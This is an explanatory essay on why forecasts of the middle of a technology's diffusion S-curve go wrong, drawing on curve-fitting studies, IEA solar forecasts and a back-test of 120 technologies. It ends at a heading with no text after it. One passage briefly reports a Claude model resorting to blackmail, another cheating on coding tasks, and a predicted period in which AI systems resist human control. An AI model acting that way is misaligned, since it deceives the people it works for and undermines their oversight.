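# Why the middle of technological transitions is hard to forecast

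## The middle of a technological transition

A technological transition is the period in which an economy adopts a new technology and reorganizes around it. The longest transitions involve what economists call general purpose technologies, which most of the economy ends up using, which keep improving, and which lead to further inventions. Electricity and computing are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence. People often remark that the beginning and end of such a transition are easier to foresee than the middle. Engineers can tell early that the technology works and will probably matter a great deal, but they badly misjudge how much will have changed after ten years. The best-known version of this observation is Amara's law, named after the American futurist Roy Amara, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate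 it in the long run.

The vocabulary for discussing this fits into one small town. Suppose the town has 100 bakeries, and one year a salesman turns up with an electric dough mixer. (The numbers are invented.) Few bakers buy at first, because few have seen a mixer at work. Each sale then shows the machine to the neighbours, and sales speed up. Eventually most of the bakers who could use a mixer own one, and sales slow again. Economists call this spread among possible users diffusion, and the path it usually takes, slow and then fast and then level, an S-curve. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve:

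N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N(t) is the number of bakeries with a mixer in year t. K is the ceiling on that number, here 80 because twenty bakeries make flatbread and will never want a mixer. The midpoint, m, is the year when the number grows fastest, and r sets how fast mixers spread. If m is 15 and r is 0.4, the town has about 1 bakery with a mixer in year 5, 10 in year 10, 40 in year 15, 70 in year 20 and 79 in year 25. Around the midpoint, about eight bakeries buy a mixer each year.

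The mixer does one job, so it is no general purpose technology. The electricity that drives it is one: the same wires run the refrigerator and the lights, and cheap motors gave somebody the idea of a mixer in the first place. The transition to electricity is therefore a bundle of S-curves, each with its own ceiling, and some of them begin only after others have levelled off. (Factories took decades to rebuild themselves around electric motors.)

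A forecaster can correctly predict how many mixers the town will own and still be wrong about how much its productivity will rise. Suppose a bakery made 1,000 loaves a week with 50 hours of work, and with a mixer makes 1,200 in the same hours. Its labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, has risen 20%, from 20 loaves to 24. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If the mixer added 30% to the bakery's equipment, and equipment earns a third of the bakery's income, economists attribute 10 points of the rise to the extra equipment (a third of 30) and the other 10 to growth in TFP. The baker also spent weeks retraining staff and rewriting recipes. Official statistics miss much of this intangible investment, so either measure can be misleading while the retraining is still going on.

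### Three meanings of "the middle"

Every forecast has an origin (the date or stage of diffusion at which someone makes it), a target (the thing and the date it is about), and a horizon (the distance between the two). When people call the middle of a transition hard to forecast, "middle" may describe any of these. They may mean a forecast made partway through diffusion, a forecast of the steep part of the diffusion curve, whenever it is made, or a forecast some 5 to 20 years ahead. That last horizon is too long to rely on next year's orders and too short to say only that the transition will happen eventually.

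In the bakery town these come apart easily.

| Made in year | About year | Made partway through? | About the steep part? | 5 to 20 years ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | no | yes | yes |
| 14 | 16 | yes | yes | no |
| 20 | 35 | yes | no | yes |

The forecast from year 0 has almost no data behind it, since no baker has bought a mixer. The forecast from year 14 covers only two years, but 16 bakeries, a fifth of the final total, will buy mixers in that time. The forecast from year 20 covers fifteen years but is the easiest, because 70 bakeries already have mixers and, unless bakers start giving them up, the answer lies between 70 and 100.

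Forecasters rarely specify what they mean by the middle of a transition. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between the arrival of AGI (roughly, AI that can do whatever human minds can do) and its spread through society. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. He is forecasting from before the curve begins, and he is estimating how long its steep part will last. The forecast has no fixed horizon because the date of AGI's arrival is unknown.

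### Hard calls and easy calls

The most public recent argument that endpoints are easier to predict than paths appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. The book opens by dividing questions about the future into hard calls and easy calls. Nobody can predict which numbers a lottery player will pick or which will come up, so the ticket will almost certainly lose. An ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can trace its molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we know where almost all paths lead," as quoted in Lincoln Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*

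They consider the date of a technology's arrival hard to predict. Their example, on the book's website under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions. He warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users predicted in 2021 that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. The prediction moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. On another page, *Resources for Part II*, they give the general reason that the outcome is often more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination."

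*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of a person playing the chess program Stockfish, who cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked out the idea years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict the turns but is quite sure of arriving, knowing only that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

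The outcomes in these examples are predictable for two different reasons. With the lottery ticket and the ice cube, almost every way things could go leads to the same kind of outcome. Stockfish and the driver steer toward a goal, so an obstacle such as a closed road changes the route but not the destination. One reader of the airport essay pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C works the same way, since the room's temperature is predictable even though the timing of the heating isn't.

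Delays in diffusion partly correct themselves. A baker who doesn't buy a mixer in a bad year may well buy one the next year, because the bakery across the road is selling cheaper bread. Suppose a forecaster misplaces the town's midpoint by five years. The forecast for year 15 is then 10 or 70 mixers, depending on the direction of the error, when the truth is 40, but the forecast for year 35 is still 80. The endpoint is easier to forecast than the middle in this example only because the forecaster already knew the ceiling. Someone who thought the ceiling was 40 would be wrong about year 35 and every year after it.

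Defenders of the claim often use climate as an example. NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, calls projecting the effect of greenhouse gases 50 years out "a very different and much more easily solved problem" than forecasting weather patterns a few weeks out. It compares this to tossing coins, where anyone can predict roughly how a thousand tosses will split even though nobody can predict a single toss. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) addresses the same question and starts by defining climate as average weather.

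That definition also shows a weakness in the comparison. Next month's weather and the climate in fifty years differ in what is forecast as well as in distance, since weather is the exact conditions on one day and climate is an average over many. An average is easier to forecast than a single case at any distance. The climate of 2100 is no easier to project than the climate of 2040, and if anything it is harder, because it depends on sixty more years of decisions about emissions. Technology also offers few averages of this sort. The share of bakeries with a mixer is easier to predict than whether one baker will buy one, but an economy goes through electrification only once, so there are no repeated cases to average over.

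Forecasts of most quantities become less accurate further into the future because surprises accumulate. Suppose productivity grows each year by some average amount plus an independent surprise that permanently changes its level. The typical forecast error then grows with the square root of time, so if one year's surprise is typically 1%, the error is typically 2% after four years and 3% after nine.

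The exceptions are processes that end in a state they do not leave, such as radioactive decay. An atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly not have decayed after one second, has a 50% chance of having decayed after one minute, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining undecayed after ten minutes. These forecasts are all of the same quantity and made from the same starting point, and the middle one is the hardest. So the claim that an endpoint can be easier to forecast than the middle is coherent. For any given technology, the question should be whether the effects of shocks along the way accumulate or fade.

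A harsher objection is that if only the endpoint is predictable, nothing that happens earlier can count against the forecast, so it can't be shown wrong in time to matter. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say their critics think its work will destroy the world. In their view, a theory of how AI training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable ones about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models but later said their theory had fitted them all along.

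Yudkowsky and Soares do point to present behaviour, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human things to do, and so are poor evidence of the alien motives the theory requires. This is a fair objection to that theory, but it does less damage to the general point about endpoints, because some endpoints rest on arguments that give no timetable. Anyone who had watched a bird could conclude that heavy things can fly, but not when people would. Wilbur Wright once guessed that it would take a thousand years. Two years later the *New York Times* suggested a million or more, and the Wright brothers flew about two months after that.

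Still, most theories that are good enough to predict an endpoint also predict something along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next month. It is reasonable to ask someone who is confident about where a technology will end up to name an earlier observation that would come out differently if they were wrong, though not necessarily to give a date.

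Calling a forecast easy doesn't settle how confident anyone should be in it. Quirk, who mostly likes the book, complains that its physics analogies hint at a certainty close to natural law. Quirk's list of the book's easy calls includes both a lottery ticket losing and superhuman AI causing human extinction, though people can calculate only the lottery odds. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that easy calls sometimes fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 airliner crash.

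Barnett and colleagues also dispute that all the paths converge. They expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can resist human control in some circumstances but not others, and people notice problems and fix them. If they are right, what people do during that period determines the outcome, so nobody can forecast the outcome without first forecasting the period.

### Structural uncertainty

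Some of the difficulty may come from forecasters who use poor methods or ignore good data, and some may come from structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty that no data or method available at the time could have removed.

The path of a pinball is hard to predict, even though everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, considers a ball bouncing between round disks 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. If the ball hits a disk slightly off the expected spot, it bounces at a different angle, and by the next disk it is about five times as far off course. After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹², about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. At that point nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it, and no ruler is fine enough to solve the problem.

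Unlike pinball, technologies do not come with known radii, so applying the definition requires working out what information was "available at the time". Suppose two towns each have one mixer in year 5, and one ends with 80 mixers and the other with 20. No method using only the sales figures could have told them apart in year 5. If the power company in the second town had already published prices that made mixers too expensive to run, the forecaster could have avoided the error by using that information. If instead the town's council banned night-time baking in year 8, after an argument that nobody had begun by year 5, the error was structural.

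The natural test of structural uncertainty is a back-test, which makes forecasts using only the data available at a past date and scores them against what happened. If a method beats the forecasts people actually made at that date, and does so for many technologies, then at least that much of their error was avoidable, and the case for structural uncertainty weakens. The tester has to choose the method before looking at the outcomes, or test it on technologies that played no part in choosing it, because trying enough formulas on past data will turn up one that fits by chance. Errors that are consistently in one direction also count against structural uncertainty, since a forecaster whose dates are always too early can learn to add a few years.

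Several findings would suggest that the middle of a technological transition is inherently hard to forecast. Very different methods, given all the data available at the time, would all fail at the same stage of the curve, and none would do much better than a crude rule such as "next year will be like this year". Giving a method more of the data that existed then would not reduce its errors. Technologies with nearly identical early records would end up very differently, or the outcome would depend on a decision that nobody had yet made.

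None of this can prove that uncertainty is structural, because a method nobody has tried might succeed and show that the error was avoidable. The error that remains under the best back-tested method is therefore an upper limit on the structural part. A forecaster who takes that limit seriously will give a range at least that wide, which is still a good forecast if the range usually contains the truth.

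## Estimating the final level from the early part of the curve

The forecaster in the bakery town could easily predict year 35 because the ceiling was known. Forecasters seldom know the ceiling. They usually have a few years of sales figures and fit a curve to them, hoping to estimate the final level from the early part.

The logistic formula gives them three numbers to find, the ceiling K, the midpoint m and the growth rate r:

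N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

At the midpoint, the number of mixers, N, is half the final level, K. The parameter r is the growth rate while N is still tiny compared with K. If r is 0.4, the number of mixers grows by about 49% a year at the start, since e^0.4 is about 1.49.

### Why early figures fix only the growth rate

There is another way to write the same curve, as a rule for how fast N grows at any moment:

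dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

The term r × N is ordinary compound growth. The bracket is the share of the market that still has no mixer, and it is the only place where the ceiling appears. When 4 of the eventual 80 bakeries have bought, the bracket equals 0.95, so sales grow at a rate of 0.38 instead of 0.40. A forecaster has to detect that difference to estimate the ceiling from sales records, and one baker putting off a purchase until spring is enough to hide it.

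While N is small, the 1 in the first formula's denominator is negligible, so N(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) × e^(rt). The growth rate of the early figures gives r, and their level gives the product K e^(−rm), but they don't determine K and m separately. Doubling the ceiling K and moving the midpoint m later by (ln 2)/r, which is 1.7 years here, gives almost the same early curve.

| Year | Mixers if the ceiling is 40 and the midpoint 13.3 | Mixers if the ceiling is 80 and the midpoint 15 |
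|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 26.7 | 40 |
| 25 | 39.6 | 78.6 |

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) plotted how badly each pair of ceiling and midpoint values fitted a slightly noisy S-curve, or sigmoid. With little data, a vast range of pairs fitted equally well. With more data, the pairs that fitted well lay along a narrow trench in the plot, and one pair fitted clearly best only when the record was long.

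If growth is known to be logistic, three perfectly accurate readings are in principle enough to determine the curve, however early they come. But early readings can't establish that growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows purely exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Below that point the ceiling has no effect on growth, so even infinitely many perfect readings would not reveal it. The same researchers simulated two epidemics, each spreading through a small group and a large one, with different immunity and incubation periods in each epidemic. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so a forecaster using those counts on day 18 would have had no reason to make different forecasts.

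New technologies often spread through different groups in this way. If the first ten mixers go to bakers who love machines, those sales contain little information about the seventy who don't. A forecaster would have to estimate the ceiling another way, such as by asking the other bakers.

### Wagenvoort's simulations

Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low, which does more harm than errors scattered evenly around the true value would. Wagenvoort (2026) measured this bias in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, using artificial diffusion records. Each had a true ceiling of 10,000, a growth rate of 0.3 and 50 yearly readings, with random noise of about 10% while diffusion was low. Wagenvoort cut the records off at stages from 1% to 95% of the ceiling, generated 10,000 versions at each stage, and fitted a logistic curve to each one.

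The first of the two fitting methods takes the logarithm of N/(K − N), which turns a logistic curve into a straight line, and finds the K that gives the straightest line. Its assumption about the noise matches how Wagenvoort generated it. The second method fits the curve directly to the raw numbers, as forecasters often do, and so assumes the wrong kind of noise.

For forecasts made at 5% diffusion, the first method's median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value, and the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.55 times that value. The second method's median was closer, at 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times. A few of its estimates were so large that the average was far too high, even though the median was too low.

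The first method's median estimate also put the midpoint too early, at seven years after the last reading instead of ten. This error and the underestimate of the ceiling are equivalent, because at a growth rate of 0.3, three years of growth multiplies N by about 2.5, the factor by which the estimated ceiling was too low. The fitted curves therefore matched the true one until about 20% diffusion, then flattened while the true one kept climbing.

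The bias lasted until the record covered 30 to 40% of the curve, though the median estimate of r stayed within about 1% of its true value throughout. Doubling the number of readings to 100, still ending at 5% diffusion, reduced the scatter but did not remove the underlying problem, because the extra readings came from the flat beginning of the curve. The bias also appeared with two other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling. With the Gompertz curve, it disappeared before the record covered 20% of the curve.

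### What earlier studies found

Marketing researchers Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found something similar in the Bass model, in which some people buy a product on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, they refitted the model to twelve innovations as later data came in. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. Studies using such models often estimated a ceiling close to the last observed number of adopters.

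Drift in the estimates doesn't prove bias by itself, because markets really do grow. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore simulated products with a fixed ceiling, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the estimated strength of imitation 30% too high. If the model's shape were the cause, a more flexible model should reduce the drift, but it increased the drift for the six innovations they tested.

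Early estimates of the ceiling are not always too low, though. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* simulated data from a more flexible model and fitted the Bass model to them. When the true curve had a longer right tail than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell as more data were added, so the early estimates had been too high. Always raising the estimated ceiling will therefore sometimes make the estimate worse.

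In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and were accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. In the bakery town, a forecaster in year 15, with 40 mixers already sold, could therefore put the ceiling between roughly 64 and 96. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence for the same rule as 95%. In his section of *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Modis mentions that some people trust no ceiling estimated before the midpoint.

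Modis, who by his own count had fitted at least 15,000 S-curves to real data, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. His remedy is to fit the curve several times, giving different weights to different data points, and keep the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, an error in the direction he had been trying to correct for. The error was within his stated margin, and he calls it bad luck.

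Sandberg and colleagues describe the same tendency, with early fits putting the ceiling at about twice the current level and the midpoint close to the present. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows abruptly at first and gently later. Their main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, while world production has kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a peak eventually.

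Outside knowledge improves estimates of the final level. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from the early part of a curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. Any single estimate was still much less certain than these averages suggest. Knowing a hard limit on the ceiling helps more, such as the fact that a disease cannot infect more people than there are in the population.

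In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) forecast the number of scientific preprints in different technical fields using S-curves and ARIMA, a standard method that extends a series from its own recent values. The two were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve's error was about a hundred times larger. They also trained a neural network on data from all the fields. Its average error on emerging technologies was 18% lower than the next best method's, so some of the forecasting error was avoidable. They note that, in general, by the time there is enough data for an accurate S-curve forecast, most of the development has already happened.

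### Amara's law as an estimation error

Wagenvoort thinks this bias can explain Amara's law. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the curve must rise slightly more steeply and reach its midpoint sooner to fit the same early readings. The resulting forecast is a little too high for the next few years and much too low for the distant future, as Amara said.

This bias fits the second half of the law much better than the first. In the simulations the long-run shortfall is more than half the ceiling, but the short-run excess is slight, much smaller than the gap between the excitement about a new technology and its sales. Most of the people who get excited have also never fitted a curve to data. The bias may explain why careful forecasters who extrapolate from data tend to be too low in the long run, but it can't explain why investors or journalists expect too much too soon.

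### A correction and its limits

If the bias is predictable, a forecaster can try to correct for it. Suppose a fit to the first few years of mixer sales gives a ceiling of 32. Wagenvoort's method simulates many towns with the same growth rate and noise but a ceiling chosen in advance, cuts each record off at about the same stage as the real one, and fits a curve to each. If those fits average 0.4 of the chosen ceiling, the method divides 32 by 0.4 and gets 80. In the simulations at 5% diffusion, the median corrected estimate was about right, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling.

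The correction works less well when the data are noisier. With the noise doubled and only 1 to 5% of the curve visible, the median corrected estimate was still 0.3 to 0.8 of the true ceiling. The method also works only if the noise scales with the curve. If the errors are a fixed size, as in a survey that is always off by about five mixers, the bias depends on the ceiling, so the forecaster would have to know the ceiling to simulate the right towns.

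Real records are noisier than the simulated ones, and some are short. Wagenvoort estimates the noise in the solar record at 0.52, compared with 0.1 in the basic simulations. The electric-car records have noise of about 0.4 and only 15 yearly readings each. In simulations with 20 readings and noise of 0.5, the bias reversed, and the fits overestimated the ceiling even when nearly the whole curve was visible. The correction for electric cars may therefore go in the wrong direction.

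Wagenvoort presents the results as demonstrations of the method, which seems right. The method projects about 9,000 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024, and electric cars at about 70% of new car sales in 2030, up from about 20% in 2024. The International Energy Agency's scenarios for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 had 6,699 gigawatts and 65%. Cars are the easier case in one way, because their share of sales can't pass 100%, about five times the 2024 level, while solar capacity has no such limit.

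### Solar and wind

In a later chapter of the thesis, Wagenvoort and three colleagues estimate a probability for each possible ceiling instead of a single best value. They start from the range of growth rates and noise seen in past technologies, then update it with the solar and wind records. They back-tested the method on 120 mature technologies. Their median estimate is that solar power has reached 2.2% of its eventual level (90% interval 0.3% to 14%) and wind power 43% (90% interval 12% to 63%).

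Solar could therefore end up anywhere from 7 to over 300 times its present size, while wind could end up between 1.6 and about 8 times its present size. The same method gives a much wider range for solar because wind's growth has begun to slow, while solar's is still almost indistinguishable from noisy exponential growth. The lower end of solar's range is fairly well defined because it describes a slowdown that starts more or less now, but the record does not constrain the upper end.

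The same contrast appears in their forecasts for 2050. Wind would supply 4 to 17 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 5, compared with just over 2 in 2024. Solar would supply 13 to 470, with a median of about 80, compared with 1.9 in 2024. The world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and it consumes about 80 petawatt-hours of useful energy a year in all forms. At the top of its range, solar would supply nearly six times that. The model uses only past diffusion, so it includes no limit on how much energy people will want. A forecaster who thinks demand will grow slowly would have good reason to cut off the top of the range, using the kind of outside knowledge that Sandberg and colleagues recommend.

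A forecaster who can't estimate the ceiling can still work out how high it must be for a plan to succeed. Wagenvoort and colleagues test whether solar would meet the IEA's net-zero milestones under different ceilings. The last milestone is 24.2 terawatts in 2050. Solar would probably miss the milestones if the ceiling is below 25 terawatts and reach them early if it is higher. Wagenvoort and colleagues think 25 is at the low end of the ceilings that fit the record.

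### The IEA's record on solar and electric cars

The IEA has long underestimated solar. According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), the editions of the agency's World Energy Outlook published from 2002 to 2010 expected the world to add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar in 2015, but it added 50. Unearthed is Greenpeace's news site and is critical of the agency, but others describe the same pattern. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted the projections year by year, and *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses his chart. The agency's main scenario kept annual installations at about their current level. Each year actual installations rose, and the agency again projected little growth from the new, higher level.

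On an S-curve, annual additions stop rising at the midpoint. So each year that the agency forecast flat solar installations, it implied that solar had just reached its midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data also tend to put the midpoint at the present. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias in curve-fitting explains the persistent underestimates of solar and of electric cars, whose projections the agency has also had to raise repeatedly. But the agency's forecasts came from an energy model, not a fitted curve, so it's hard to see how the bias could be the whole explanation.

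The agency's explanation is that the scenarios were never predictions. The main one worked out where existing policies would lead, and Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* describes the outlook's scenarios as "different possible futures". This defence is reasonable up to a point. If governments keep adding subsidies, a scenario that assumes no new ones will come out too low without anyone having made a mistake, and a critic who scores it as a forecast is judging it by the wrong standard.

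But the outlooks also contain scenarios that assume much stronger policy, and a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar (pv magazine, *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*, 2025). The same outlooks' projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

The IEA also publishes explicit five-year forecasts of renewable energy. Carbon Brief found in 2016 that these, too, had consistently been too low. Each showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, although growth had increased every year for a decade. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*, the agency's 2021 forecast of that year's wind and solar growth was nearly 40% above the one it had made in May 2020. The pandemic accounts for some of this revision, since the agency had expected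 it to hit renewables hard.

Commercial forecasters, who publish predictions rather than scenarios, made similar errors. The trade publication PV Tech reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 gigawatts of new solar in 2021, and later raised this to between 160 and 209. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 in 2020, during the pandemic. BloombergNEF acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it.

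So the defence covers the main scenarios in the outlooks, and perhaps some of their worst misses, but not the forecasts. Errors that run in the same direction for so long are partly avoidable. A forecaster in 2016 could have seen that renewable additions had grown every year of the previous decade and adopted the rule that each year's additions would be larger than the last. Nobody could have used that rule to predict when the growth would stop.

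## Where on the curve forecasts go most wrong

To predict when growth will stop, a forecaster has to get both the height and the timing of the curve right. Errors in height and timing matter most at different points on the curve, so it helps to consider timing separately. Suppose the forecaster in the bakery town already knows that 80 bakeries will eventually have a mixer and that mixers spread at a growth rate of 0.4, but has the midpoint wrong by s years.

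If the midpoint comes s years late, the whole curve slides s years to the right. The number of mixers in any year is then the number the forecaster expected s years earlier. For a small s, the shortfall is roughly s times the speed of growth:

error ≈ r × N × (1 − N/K) × s

The product N × (1 − N/K) is close to zero at the start, when the number of mixers, N, is tiny, and at the end, when N is close to the ceiling, K. It is largest at the midpoint, where N is half of K. There, each year of delay leaves the town with r × K/4, or eight, fewer mixers. In year 5 or year 25, a year of delay leaves it with about half a mixer fewer.

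When the timing could be off by several years, the curve bends too much over that span for this shortcut to be accurate, so the forecaster needs the full logistic formula. For example, another technology might have a growth rate of 0.3 and a midpoint expected in year 20, give or take five years. The table shows its level as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Year | Midpoint in year 25 | Midpoint in year 20 | Midpoint in year 15 | Range in points | Highest ÷ lowest |
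|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 19 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | 18 | 50 | 82 | 64 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 82 | 95 | 98.9 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 35 | 95 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 4.5 | 1.05 |

The forecast for year 20 is nearly useless because it only narrows adoption to between a fifth and four fifths of the eventual users. The forecast for year 35 is excellent, although the forecaster is just as unsure about the midpoint. Wagenvoort derives the same factor, N × (1 − N/K), for random disturbances to a logistic curve, so ordinary year-to-year scatter also moves the adoption level most at the midpoint.

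### When the middle is not the worst part

The errors in the table peak in the middle of the transition because they are measured in percentage points. Dividing the error by N gives r × (1 − N/K) × s, which is largest at the start and shrinks as adoption approaches the ceiling. In year 5 the highest forecast is 19 times the lowest. The local power company could ignore the difference because both forecasts are so small, but a mixer manufacturer has to decide whether to build a factory for 0.2% of the eventual market or 4.7% of it.

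The hump in forecast error also depends on knowing the ceiling at least roughly. Suppose the ceiling could be 20% higher or lower than expected, which is about the precision Debecker and Modis found possible once half the curve is visible. In the worst cases of both errors combined, the level in year 20 could be anywhere from 15% to 98% of the expected ceiling, a range of about 83 points. The range in year 35 is about 44 points, so the middle is still the worst part. But if the ceiling could be half or double what the forecaster expects, the range is about 154 points in year 20 and 152 in year 35, and it never falls below 150 after that.

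In percentage points, the middle is the hardest part to forecast only for someone who already has a fair idea of the ceiling. Otherwise, the forecast range widens until about the midpoint and then stays wide, as it does for solar power. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the thesis chapter on solar and wind, narrowed the 90% range for solar output in 2050 from 13–470 petawatt-hours to about 18–290, but the top of the new range is still about 16 times the bottom.

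### The back-test of 120 technologies

The same chapter contains a direct test of where forecasts go wrong. Wagenvoort and three colleagues collected 1,362 records of things spreading over time, the oldest being monasteries in the twelfth century, and narrowed them to 120 mature technologies. Each record they kept had at least ten readings, five of them from before the technology reached 35% of its estimated ceiling, and the technology had to have passed 80% of that ceiling. They also cut off any later period of decline and kept only one record of each technology.

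For each technology, the researchers hid the data from after it reached 5% of its ceiling, forecast the rest, and then did the same from 10%, 25% and 50%. Only 68 technologies had the five early readings needed to forecast from 5%. The curve they fitted resembles the logistic but grows fastest at about 46% of the ceiling. They combined the early readings with a broad prior assumption, the same for every technology, that the ceiling probably lies far above the current level.

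To score a forecast, they took the date on which the technology actually reached a given level and compared that level with the forecast for the same date. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, ignoring its sign, so a forecast of twice the true level scores the same as a forecast of half. These are the median errors for forecasts made at 5%:

| Level actually reached | Median log error | As a factor |
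|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0.87 | 2.4 |

Wagenvoort and colleagues describe the forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, but the thesis's own figures are a little worse than that for every level from 25% up. The discrepancy seems to come from treating a log error of 1 as an error of 100%, when it means a forecast 2.7 times the actual value or 63% below it. Even so, a typical error of a factor of two and a half is respectable for forecasts, some of which looked a century ahead.

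The errors rise, stay high while the technology climbs from about 30% to about 80% of its ceiling, and then fall somewhat. The researchers were surprised that forecasts of the 60% level are less accurate than forecasts of the final level, and write that "we do not fully understand this". They suspect that the curve is slightly the wrong shape and that their prior assumptions contribute.

In the supplementary material, the growth rates estimated from the early data were typically only about three quarters of the rates that fitted the full records. In a simulation of 120 invented technologies, with known ceilings and growth rates set 25% too low, the median log error was 0.17 at the 10% level, 0.40 at 50% and 0.13 at 95%, the same rise and fall.

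Suppose the forecaster in the bakery town knows the ceiling is 80 and makes the forecast when 4 bakeries have mixers, but estimates the growth rate at 0.3 instead of the true 0.4. In year 10 the forecast is about 8 mixers and the true number is between 9 and 10. In year 15 the forecast is 26 against a true 40, and in year 22 it is 64 against 75. By year 30 the two differ by less than two mixers. Because the estimated growth rate is slightly too low, the forecast runs later each year, and the gap in mixers widens until the true number levels off near the ceiling and the forecast catches up. In this case the error is largest in the middle even as a proportion of the true number.

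The simulated errors have the same shape as the real ones but are smaller. At the 50% level, the simulated error is less than half the real one. Near the ceiling it almost vanishes, while the real forecasts are still typically off by a factor of 2.4. The main difference there is that the simulated forecasters were given the ceiling, while the real method had to estimate it.

The back-test is therefore fairly weak evidence that the middle is especially hard to forecast. The typical error is a factor of 2.8 at the halfway level, only slightly worse than 2.4 at the end, and in percentage points the error is larger at the end. A forecast that is too low by the typical factor gives 18% when the technology has reached 50%, which is 32 points short, and 42% when it has reached 100%, which is 58 points short.

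Some of the difficulty in the middle also looks avoidable. When the researchers used narrower prior assumptions based on roughly how far along the technology was, errors fell substantially, most of all at intermediate levels. They argue that an analyst could judge the stage by whether growth has visibly begun to slow. In the back-test, however, they knew the stage from hindsight, and their very wide estimate of how far along solar is suggests that the stage is harder to judge in real time.

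On the other side, all three S-curves the researchers compared did worse at the 70% level than at 100%. This is only weak evidence of structural uncertainty, because the curves are closely related and they gave them all the same assumptions about the ceiling and the noise.

### Years instead of percentages

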